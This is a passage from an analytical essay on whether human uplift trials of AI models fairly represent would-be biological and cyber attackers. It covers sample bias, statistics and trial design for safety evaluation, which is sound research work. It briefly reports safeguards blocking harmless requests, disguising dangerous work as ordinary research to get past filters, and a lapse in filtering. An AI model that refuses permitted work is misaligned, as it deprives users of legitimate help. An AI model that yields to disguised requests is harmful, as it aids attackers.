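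Participants also know which arm they are in. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that nobody can hide a chatbot from the person using it, so part of the measured effect may come from what people expect AI to do for them. Someone who believes the assistant makes a task feasible may try harder. This distorts estimates of what the model itself contributes. It is less clearly a distortion in a forecast of misuse, because attackers have expectations about AI too, and theirs may be higher or lower than those of a student in Boston.

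Camerer's defence of laboratory experiments depends on a close match between the laboratory and the field. An uplift team can make its trial more realistic in some ways, for example by giving participants more hours or having them work in groups. But it can't let them do something terrible in secret and risk prison if they fail, so in those respects his defence doesn't cover even a well-designed trial.

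## Do such samples overstate or understate the danger?

Some differences between recruits and attackers make a model look safer than it is, and others make it look more dangerous. A trial overstates the danger if someone who takes its result at face value would expect the model to cause more successful attacks than it would, and understates it if they would expect fewer.

### Why the danger may be greater than a trial suggests

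Paid recruits are probably less motivated than a determined attacker, who may keep trying for years. Over that time, a small gain measured in a short trial can lead to many more successes.

Recruits may also be unskilled at using AI. In the Cambridge laboratory trial, many participants never showed the models a photograph, and both arms rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Someone who had used a chatbot daily for a year might have photographed a failing cell culture and asked what was wrong. But participants in that trial who had more AI experience did not gain more. They may have rated YouTube higher only because people learn manual work better from video than from text, and practice with chatbots would not change that.

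A null result from an old model is poor evidence about a new one. Anthropic notes that a 2023 experiment found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI, while its own trials with a similar design found clear gains with 2025 models. The participants and graders differed too, so better models may not explain the whole change. Results from a trial of real attackers would go out of date just as quickly, so this isn't a fault of the sample.

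Trials that only count successes also miss other gains. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), a review of real misuse, looks at how AI changes the speed, scale and depth of an operation. A skilled person who would succeed anyway doesn't raise a trial's success rate by finishing in a week instead of three months, but could use the time saved for another attempt.

### Ten skilled people among a thousand

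An average can hide most of the danger if a few people gain much more than the rest. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people would attempt an attack and ten of them are skilled.

| | Novices | Skilled people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance of success without AI | 0.1% | 5% | |
| Chance of success with AI | 0.14% | 15% | |
| Expected successes without AI | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.49 |
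| Expected successes with AI | 1.39 | 1.50 | 2.89 |
| Rise | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

The ten skilled people account for 72% of the rise. A perfect trial of novices would give a risk ratio of 1.4, although the expected number of successful attacks almost doubles.

Such a trial would also be too large to run. By the usual approximation, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.14% takes about 118,000 people per arm, while detecting a rise from 5% to 15% takes about 140. So the larger part of the danger, which comes from skilled people, is also easier to measure, if a team can find 280 of them.

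The result depends heavily on the assumption that one attacker in a hundred is skilled. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year. If each works for 30 years, that makes about 300,000 people, or roughly one American in 1,100. If only they counted as skilled, and they were as likely as anyone else to attempt an attack, they would account for about 18% of the rise instead of 72%, and novices would be the bigger worry.

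The true share could be higher, because people without doctorates can have useful laboratory skills, and several known attackers were trained scientists. It could also be lower. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon".

Whether skilled people gain more is also uncertain. In chemistry tests of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that people with more expertise got more out of the model, though non-experts also did better with it than with the internet alone. But several experts who tested the earlier Claude Mythos Preview told Anthropic that the model helps most where the user knows least. One of them warned that people may think so partly because they can't spot errors outside their own field.

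In a planning exercise in plant biology, six biologists with PhDs each worked with an AI specialist and Claude Mythos 5 for 16 hours. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist outscored all three teams with a plant disease specialist. If the specialists would have been ahead without AI, the generalists must have gained more from it. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans.

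This evidence is thin because each exercise had five or six teams and no team worked without AI. It suggests that the largest gains may go to people with solid general training who lack a particular specialty. Trials of novices or leading specialists leave these people out.

### Do trials of novices warn too late?

Even if novices and skilled people eventually gain equally, skilled people may gain sooner. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed. A skilled person can already do eight of them and needs help with two, whereas a novice needs help with all ten. If the model gives correct, usable help with each step with probability a, and the steps are independent, then:

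skilled person's chance of success = a²

novice's chance of success = a¹⁰

| Chance that the model's help with a step is good enough | Skilled person succeeds | Novice succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 49% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 81% | 35% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% |

When the model is right 70% of the time, a trial of novices would show very little uplift, although a skilled person already has an even chance of succeeding. A developer that waited for novices to succeed before adding safeguards might by then have released several models that were useful to trained people. On this argument, uplift among skilled people is an early sign of what novices will be able to do later.

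Novices still need testing because there are far more of them than skilled people, and they gain more as the model improves. In the table, an improvement from 90% to 99% gives the novice 55 percentage points and the skilled person only 17.

The argument assumes that both people attempt the same task. Experts may want to do something harder, in which case models can help novices first. WDBO quotes Anthropic as saying that its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company had therefore aimed those models' safeguards mostly at novices, expecting models to help novices recreate known weapons before they could help experts with advanced research.

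These positions are compatible. A model could help a trained person recreate a known weapon before it could help a novice do so, and long before it could help an expert design a new one. Testing only novices on known weapons and experts on new ones would miss the help to trained people, the earliest of these developments.

The scientists in Anthropic's 2026 misuse cases used models that predate its Fable and Mythos series. Andrew Weber, who reviewed the findings before publication, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic itself did not claim to know what the scientists intended. But the cases show trained people seeking help from models whose safeguards were not designed mainly with them in mind.

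### Why the danger may be smaller than a trial suggests

A laboratory trial gives participants equipment, materials and legal safety, so applying its success rates directly to attackers could greatly overstate how many would succeed.

Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of a biological attack is less well understood than the laboratory side, which most evaluations test. AI might remove obstacles on the operational side too.

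Participants also often use models without safeguards, whereas an attacker may get a refusal or a ban. This objection is strong for a person who asks blunt questions and gives up easily, but weaker for a trained scientist. Anthropic writes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Safeguards can also fail to run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that the company disclosed in August 2026. The gap is a reason not to assume that every user faces the safeguards a developer publicly describes, though it doesn't mean an attacker took advantage of it.

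Written trials leave out the most of what a real attack involves. In the trial of Claude Opus 4, people with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those without it, yet Anthropic reported that every participant's plan had critical failures. If nobody's plan would have worked, following the plans exactly would have produced no successful attacks in either arm. The higher scores therefore don't show that attacks would become two and a half times as common, but they do show that the plans were closer to working, which matters if a later model or a more skilled person could fix the remaining failures.

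Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments may create a false sense of security if they count on a lack of tacit knowledge to stop people from carrying out a plan. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire practical skill alone. But he worked with chemicals, not living organisms, and a case chosen because the person succeeded can't show how many others failed.

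Participants may also be more capable than most would-be attackers. The Cambridge group had above-average reasoning scores, so its results probably overstate how often ordinary novices would succeed. They don't necessarily overstate uplift, since AI seemed to help people with high and low scores about equally.

Whether such samples are more likely to overstate or understate the danger depends on the result and how it is used. Anyone who treats scores on written plans as a forecast of completed attacks will almost certainly overestimate the danger, but using a null result from novices with an old model to judge what trained people can do with a new one is more likely to lead to an underestimate.

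### How Anthropic read its trial of Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They included filters to block certain information about weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. The human trial was part of the evidence, and Anthropic gives the results in its system card, the testing report it publishes with a new model.

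| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic's analysis treated a ratio of up to 2.8 as acceptable. It treated a ratio of at least 5, or a raw gain of at least 0.8, as a sign of significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided the result was too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

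That was a sensible way to read such a small trial. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, with the score for Claude Opus 4 unchanged, the ratio would have been 2.8. Replacing one or two contractors in a group of about nine could have shifted the average that much.

Because the control group averaged 25%, the trial could have left open the possibility of significant risk but could not have reached the upper limit on either measure, which would have indicated such risk. Even perfect scores with AI would have given a ratio of only 4, and the raw gain, if that means the difference between the average scores, could not have exceeded 0.75. More capable recruits would have put the limits even further out of reach.

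The same trial supported Anthropic's decision to release Claude Sonnet 4 with its ordinary safeguards. Anthropic had tested an early version of the model that was probably less capable than the final one, but it did not expect further testing to change its decision. Its other evaluations also put Claude Sonnet 4 below the level of concern.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*) that people in a trial performed significantly better with Claude Opus 4 than with Google search or earlier models. Besides the trial, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites the model's stronger performance on test tasks and outside testers who found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before.

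After releasing its previous model, Anthropic had decided to apply safeguards to the next one whether or not it had established a need for them. It wanted to have the safeguards ready and to gain experience with them. A lower score in the trial would therefore probably not have changed the decision.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy also required a higher standard if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Under that rule, an unrepresentative or inconclusive trial can't exempt a model from the higher standard.

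Most developers had less evidence from human trials. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute assessed seven companies and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial, though OpenAI and Meta had published trials of older models in 2024.

### The weight of human trials in 2026

In Anthropic's 2026 system cards, human trials play a limited role in the decision about known weapons. For Claude Mythos Preview, PhD biologists wrote laboratory protocols, which graders checked for 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic had set the threshold for notable performance at an average of fewer than 1.8 failures. People using the model averaged 4.3, but the company still applied its safeguards for known weapons.

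Two months later, Anthropic wrote that it would assume by default that Claude Mythos 5 could give significant help with known weapons, "without compelling evidence to the contrary". By September, it was treating Claude Mythos 5.1 the same way because the model was generally more capable than its predecessors. Anthropic also said it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. Once a developer assumes that a model has crossed a threshold, another trial with novices matters mainly if the developer wants to relax the safeguards.

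Human tests carry more weight for the novel weapons threshold, which Anthropic says none of these models has crossed. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mostly on experts' ratings of the model's help. It would have considered the top rating a meaningful sign if a third of the experts, and at least three, had given it, but none did. It also reported that no participant in a separate trial produced a plan without critical shortcomings.

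A failure like that is informative only if the participants resemble the people the threshold describes. These participants were biologists without weapons expertise rather than a funded team with months to work. Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluations are "bounded measurements of model capability under controlled conditions". For Claude Mythos 5, five teams of three again produced no plan without critical gaps, but the company still placed the model near the threshold and restricted access to its advanced biology capabilities.

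### Can a null result support a claim of safety?

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers with a non-significant result run an equivalence test to check whether the data are precise enough to rule out an effect larger than a stated limit. They suggest planning a trial to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, for example a ratio of 5.

By that standard, the Cambridge trial is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not make people like its participants five times as likely to finish the same work in eight weeks. The interval for its main outcome ended at 2.62, well below 5. That is also just below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, though a common textbook formula puts the upper end at 2.83. The trial is not evidence that those models gave little help to trained people, or that newer models would give novices little help.

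How far a null result should reassure a developer also depends on what the developer believed before. Suppose it thought there was a 30% chance that a model gave dangerous uplift, and that a trial wrongly signals danger 5% of the time when there is none. If d is the chance that the trial detects a real danger, then after a null result:

remaining chance of danger = 0.3 × (1 − d) ÷ [0.3 × (1 − d) + 0.7 × 0.95]

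| Chance of detecting a real danger | Chance of danger after a null result |
|---|---|
| 36% | 22% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 2% |

The first row uses the Cambridge trial's chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. All three rows assume that the danger, if it existed, would show up in the participants' results. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it wouldn't, perhaps because AI helps only trained people. If a trial with 95% detection then found no effect, the remaining probability of danger would be about 9% instead of 2%. Recruiting more people of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

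Whether 9% is low enough depends on the cost of each mistake. If M is the cost of missing a real danger and F is the cost of a false alarm, stronger safeguards are worthwhile when the chance of danger is greater than:

F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is about 9%, so doubt about who took part could affect whether the safeguards are justified. If it is 100 times as bad, the limit is about 1%, and none of the null results above would justify doing without the safeguards.

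Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is the worse mistake here, which is plausible when the danger is a pandemic. But false alarms also do harm. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 were stricter than ideal and sometimes blocked harmless requests. Some blocked work could be medically valuable, since research on dangerous substances can lead to treatments. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

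Some mistakes are also easier to correct than others. When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it kept the option of returning to its ordinary safeguards if further testing showed that the model didn't need the stronger ones. But a developer that wrongly concludes a model is safe and lets anyone download it can't take back the copies.

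## Which study designs would make the results apply more widely?

Recruiting more people of the same kind hardly reduces the doubt about whom they represent, so a research team has to change who takes part, how they prepare or how long they work. It can also test afterwards how much the result depends on the sample. Each of these remedies takes extra resources and addresses only some of the differences between recruits and attackers.

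### Fixed numbers at several levels of skill

A team can recruit a set number of people at each level of training, say 200 beginners, 200 science graduates and 200 people with doctorates, instead of accepting whoever answers a notice. It can then measure uplift at each level and detect a large gain among a few trained people, which an overall average could hide.

The main drawback of studying three groups is that it takes more participants. If 200 people are just enough to detect uplift in one group, three groups need 600. Specialists also charge more. At hypothetical rates of $25, $50 and $150 an hour, 40 hours of work per person would cost $200,000 for the beginners, $400,000 for the graduates and $1.2 million for the specialists. A team that can afford only one group might do best with the graduates, who come closest to the people described in Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for known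 weapons.

One task may not suit participants of every skill level. Nearly all beginners can fail an exercise that is routine for a biologist, and neither group will then show much uplift. Scoring how many steps participants complete shows uplift better than scoring only whether they finish.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring participants' expertise and AI proficiency before assigning them to arms. In trials with fewer than 500 people, it recommends assigning them in small balanced batches within each level, so that chance doesn't put most of the specialists in one arm.

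Recruiting a fixed number of people at each skill level corrects the mix of skill levels, but not the self-selection within each level. Biologists who agree to spend 40 hours on a study may be less busy than other biologists, or more curious about AI.

### Training until people stop improving

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed several people who had run uplift studies. Most thought that participants in a test of a model's maximum capability should be trained to use AI or already be familiar with it. Many said that participants often use the model less than researchers expect, although some rely on it so heavily that they forget to also search the web.

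A short introduction to the model may not be enough, so a team could have participants practise on unrelated tasks until their scores level off. Because real users will have years to learn the model, this practice reduces the error from testing inexperienced participants. Paying 150 people $25 an hour for 20 hours of practice would cost $75,000.

If only the AI arm gets the training, its participants may also pick up some knowledge of the subject, which would inflate the measured uplift. McCaslin and colleagues suggest training both arms. But control participants would then know what they are missing, which could make them more tempted to use AI secretly.

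A team could also randomly give half the participants four hours of training and the other half twenty. Comparing uplift between the halves would show how much the extra training affects it. Subgroup analyses like those in the Cambridge trial can't show this, because people who arrive with AI experience differ from others in many ways.

Training participants makes the results more relevant to skilled users and less so to today's average novice. The results also don't show how well people will use a later model that works differently.

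### Experts as their own comparison

Experts are scarce and differ widely in ability, so a trial that splits 30 of them into two arms is very imprecise. A crossover trial instead compares each expert with themselves, on one task done with AI and another of similar difficulty done without it. Half the experts use AI first and half use it second. Each task is also done with AI by half the experts and without it by the other half, so neither the order nor any difference in difficulty favours AI.

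The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the same person's scores on the two tasks:

people needed in a crossover trial ÷ people needed in a two-arm trial = (1 − ρ) ÷ 2

Testing each expert both with and without AI reduces the number of experts a study needs, because each one provides two scores. If the correlation between those scores (ρ) is 0.7, 30 experts give as precise an estimate as 200 in a two-arm trial. Even if the scores are uncorrelated, 100 experts are enough.

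A crossover trial, in which each person works both with and without AI, needs two equally difficult tasks, which takes piloting. The larger problem is that people who use AI first remember what they learned when they later work without it. If AI raises scores by 10 points and they keep 4 of those points, their measured gain is only 6, and the average over both orders is 8. Crossover trials therefore suit short planning or troubleshooting tasks better than laboratory skills that people learn over weeks.

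Having each participant work both with and without AI reduces chance error, the main weakness of small expert studies, but it doesn't correct for who volunteers. It may make selection worse, because every participant must work without AI for half the time, and some of METR's programmers refused to.

### Teams, outside help and professional attackers

Assigning whole teams to each arm is expensive, but it makes the participants more like the groups that some safety policies describe. It also lets teammates share advice without contaminating the control arm. A team of strangers still lacks the trust and discipline of people who have lived or worked together for years. Recruiting existing groups, such as student clubs, would help a little.

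A cheaper step is to let participants in both arms write to experts and ask questions online, which the Cambridge trial's rules did not allow. The study would still compare people with and without AI, but participants in both arms would be more like an attacker with knowledgeable contacts. However, some of the replies might come from chatbots, and the team could not easily tell which ones did.

In studies of cyberattacks, professional red-teamers are closer in skill to real intruders than students or freelance developers are, though they would not risk prison as real intruders do. Hiring 130 of them for two eight-hour days, about the scale of the Tularosa study, would cost $312,000 at a hypothetical $150 an hour.

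Biology has no equivalent profession, though biodefence scientists with security clearances might come closest. The people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed warned that participants with clearances may know much more about the field than many attackers.

### Longer trials and pay for progress

Longer trials reduce the error from giving participants too little time, and tying pay to success reduces the error from too little effort. McCaslin and colleagues suggest an hourly rate that suits participants' skills, plus bonuses for milestones. Milestones are useful because few novices reach the end. At the Cambridge control arm's success rates, a $500 bonus for the main outcome would have gone to 6.6% of participants and cost an average of $33 per person. A $100 bonus for each of the five exercises would have given at least 78% of participants something and cost an average of $170 per person.

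Wages cost far more than bonuses. Doubling the Cambridge trial to 16 weeks would have raised the wage bill, at $25 an hour, from about $600,000 to $1.2 million. A longer trial also gives participants more time to drop out and the developer more time to replace the model. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that developers could guarantee a fixed version of the model for the length of a study. This would protect the comparison between the arms, but the version may be obsolete by the end. Publishing results for several dates during the trial would at least show whether the gap between the arms was growing or shrinking.

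Paying for success also tempts participants in the control arm to cheat. The practitioners' remedies include staggered schedules that keep the two arms apart, restricted laptops, and an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Some also proposed removing rule-breakers from the data.

Removing control participants who used AI is risky because they may be the ones who were struggling, and without them the control arm would look better than it was. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a main analysis that counts everyone in their assigned arm, and a second one that adjusts for rule-breaking. Anything participants admit under an amnesty would be useful for the second analysis.

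Even a large bonus doesn't reproduce an attacker's motive. A participant who fails still goes home with their wages.

### Reweighting to a described target

Once a team has measured uplift for several types of participant, it can weight the results to match a target population. Nobody knows the mix of attackers, so it makes sense to describe several possible mixes before seeing the results and report the weighted uplift for each.

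Suppose AI raises the success rate by 2 percentage points among beginners, 6 among graduates and 12 among specialists.

| Assumed mix of attackers | Beginners | Graduates | Specialists | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly beginners | 80% | 15% | 5% | 3.1 points |
| Mostly graduates | 20% | 60% | 20% | 6.4 points |
| Mostly specialists | 10% | 20% | 70% | 9.8 points |

If the developer's limit is 10 points, the model is below it in all three cases, so nobody needs to determine who the attackers are. If the limit is 5 points, whether the model is below it depends on the mix of attackers.

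The method becomes harder with more characteristics. Three levels each of training, AI proficiency and free time make 27 types, and a trial of 150 people would have fewer than six of each on average. Researchers then have to use a statistical model that estimates the result for each type partly from data on similar types. The model can help when a type has few participants, but it can only extrapolate to a type that has none. The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues saw such adjustments as a useful complement to good design, not a substitute for it. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) is one guide to the literature on these methods.

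### How different would attackers have to be?

Reweighting works only for characteristics that the team measured. A sensitivity analysis estimates how much an unmeasured characteristic would have to matter to overturn the conclusion.

Suppose a trial finds a gain of 3 points, and the developer's limit is 10. The worry is that attackers are more persistent than participants and that AI helps persistent people more. Let s be the share of persistent people in the sample, p their share among attackers, and d the extra gain that persistent people get from AI. If attackers otherwise respond as participants do, then:

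attackers' gain = 3 + (p − s) × d

The conclusion fails if (p − s) × d is at least 7 points. Suppose 20% of participants are persistent.

| Share of attackers who are persistent | Extra gain needed to reach the limit | Implied gain, persistent people | Implied gain, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.75 points | 10 points | 1.25 points |
| 60% | 17.5 points | 17 points | −0.5 points |
| 40% | 35 points | 31 points | −4 points |

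If 40% of attackers are persistent, the conclusion fails only if AI makes everyone else clearly worse at the task, which seems unlikely. If all attackers are persistent, an extra gain of 8.75 points from persistence is enough to overturn the conclusion. The team can judge whether that is plausible by comparing it with the differences in gain between groups it did measure. If specialists gained 10 points more than beginners, an extra 8.75 for persistence would not be surprising.

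The calculation should also use the upper end of the confidence interval. If the interval runs up to 8 points, the gap to the limit is 2 points instead of 7, and an extra gain of 2.5 points closes it when all attackers are persistent. Small trials have wide intervals, so they will usually fail this test, whoever took part.

Statisticians are still developing formal versions of such methods, and *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) is a recent example. It cites *Assessing external validity over worst-case subpopulations* (2022), which concerns an approach that doesn't require describing the attackers. Researchers look for the group of participants, above a minimum size, for whom the result is worst, which in an uplift study would be the group AI helped most. If the most-helped tenth of participants gained less than the limit on average, the conclusion would hold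 for any population in which no type of person is more than ten times as common as in the sample. Finding that tenth reliably takes a large trial, because in a small one luck will make some people seem to have gained a lot.

### The size of the effect, or only its direction

*Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) distinguishes generalizing the size of an effect from generalizing only its sign, meaning whether the treatment helps or harms. Estimating the size for a new population requires the detailed information that reweighting uses, while estimating the sign requires less. If an effect has the same sign in several deliberately varied groups, it probably has that sign in a new population too, provided that the effect there falls within the range of the effects in those groups.

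A partial conjunction test assesses whether at least r of K groups have an effect in the expected direction. Its p-value is the r-th smallest of the groups' p-values, multiplied by K − r + 1. Suppose four groups of recruits have one-sided p-values of 0.004, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20. The test gives 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 for at least three groups and 1 × 0.20 = 0.20 for all four, so at the 5% level there is evidence of an effect in at least three groups, but not enough to conclude that all four have one.

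| Claim | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps at least one group | 4 × 0.004 | 0.016 |
| AI helps at least two | 3 × 0.01 | 0.03 |
| AI helps at least three | 2 × 0.02 | 0.04 |
| AI helps all four | 1 × 0.20 | 0.20 |

At the usual 5% level, the trial supports the claim for at least three groups but not for all four.

Choosing the groups is partly guesswork. In a simulation based on data from microcredit trials, *AExGym* (2024) compared ways of picking a few sites to predict whether the effect at the others would be positive or negative. Picking sites at random did better than a method designed to be optimal. This is only one dataset, but it is a reason not to assume that two or three carefully chosen groups of recruits will cover the range of users.

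Combining separate studies is harder still. Slough and Tyson's *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication* (2025) develops a formal framework for combining evidence across studies. According to *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024), Slough and Tyson's earlier work emphasises whether studies match in treatment, control condition and measurement. The Cambridge trial and the written study by Scale AI and SecureBio both estimated a positive effect overall, but they measured such different things that their agreement provides little support for either result.

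The direction of an effect is rarely enough to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A developer usually needs to know whether the model helps a lot, and a model can help every group only slightly. Direction is more useful for choosing between safeguards. If a new filter reduces uplift among students, graduates and red-teamers alike, a developer has good reason to expect it to hinder attackers too, even if nobody can say by how much.

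### What the reporting standards ask

Outside readers cannot do any of these calculations unless the researchers describe their participants properly. Two proposals set out what that description should contain.

STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 scored criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says that STREAM explicitly excludes human trials. This is true of the scored criteria, but an appendix gives provisional advice on uplift studies. It says researchers should state which features they were looking for in participants, how they defined terms such as "novice", how they recruited, and what AI experience and training participants had. Researchers who use a convenience sample should also explore how it may have affected the results.

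The appendix isn't scored, so a developer could meet all 28 of STREAM's criteria and say almost nothing about the participants in its uplift trial. This is a significant gap because in one of STREAM's examples of good reporting, a trial with novices is the main evidence about a model's risk.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has 33 guidelines written specifically for trials. Researchers following them should define the target population, compare it with the people who took part, and say when readers should not extend the result to others. They should also report how many people they screened, enrolled and analysed, record effort, and examine withdrawals in each arm.

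The paper also provides a template for stating a result with its limits. It includes the population and task, the kind of AI access, the comparison, the study period, the estimated change with its confidence interval, and a note that any broader claim requires further evidence. Under this template, a claim from the Cambridge trial would apply only to novices, most of them undergraduates, who used mid-2025 models for eight weeks.

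Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, as the paper acknowledges. Its recommended significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims could do harm in safety work if a team applied it mechanically. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 0.05 threshold has only about a 50% chance at 0.005, so a team that treated every p-value above 0.005 as reassuring would miss more real dangers. The paper does warn against reading p-values as pass or fail, and it suggests considering equivalence tests for claims that an effect is small.

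Pay is the most surprising omission. STREAM's scored criteria cover how researchers motivated the people whose scores serve as a benchmark's baseline, but its reporting advice for uplift trials doesn't mention pay. The 33 guidelines cover who funded the researchers, but not what the researchers paid participants.

To let readers judge a sample, researchers should state at least:

- **Intended population:** whom the participants stand in for, which threshold or decision the result should inform, and which people it does not cover.
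- **Recruitment:** where the team advertised and what the notice promised, how many people it invited, screened, rejected and enrolled, and whether any of them worked for the developer.
- **Pay:** the hourly rate or fee, the terms of any bonus, and how many people in each arm earned it.
- **Attrition:** how many people left each arm, when and why, and how the analysis treated them.

Security sometimes justifies keeping details of a task secret. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from it. But an hourly wage or a dropout rate seems unlikely to help an attacker, so researchers can publish nearly everything on this list.

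### People who intend harm

No study design supplies participants who intend to hurt people. In the sensitivity formula, the share of such people is zero in the sample and 100% among attackers. With a gain of 3 points and a limit of 10, the conclusion fails if malice, or something that accompanies it, adds 7 points to the gain from AI, and a trial without malicious participants can't measure that effect.

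Cyber researchers could recruit people convicted of hacking, much as criminologists recruit burglars in prison. These participants would be a little closer to real attackers because they once had criminal intent, but they would be taking part lawfully, and the sample would exclude hackers who were never caught. Far too few people have been convicted of biological attacks to do the same for biological studies.

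One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested learning from staggered product launches, in which some customers get a new model before others. Comparing the two groups would cover a product's real users, including any malicious ones. This could work well for measuring ordinary productivity. Biological attacks are too rare to compare in this way, and a developer that expected the model to increase them should not release it to find out. Online fraud is common enough to count, but criminals in the later group could use another company's model.

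Another practitioner suggested using AI agents as extra participants in pilot studies. This can reveal badly designed tasks cheaply, but Paskov and colleagues warn that agents may behave differently from people. An agent told to play a terrorist would be one more stand-in that nobody has compared with the real person. Reports of actual misuse are a better way to find out which kinds of people a sample has left out.
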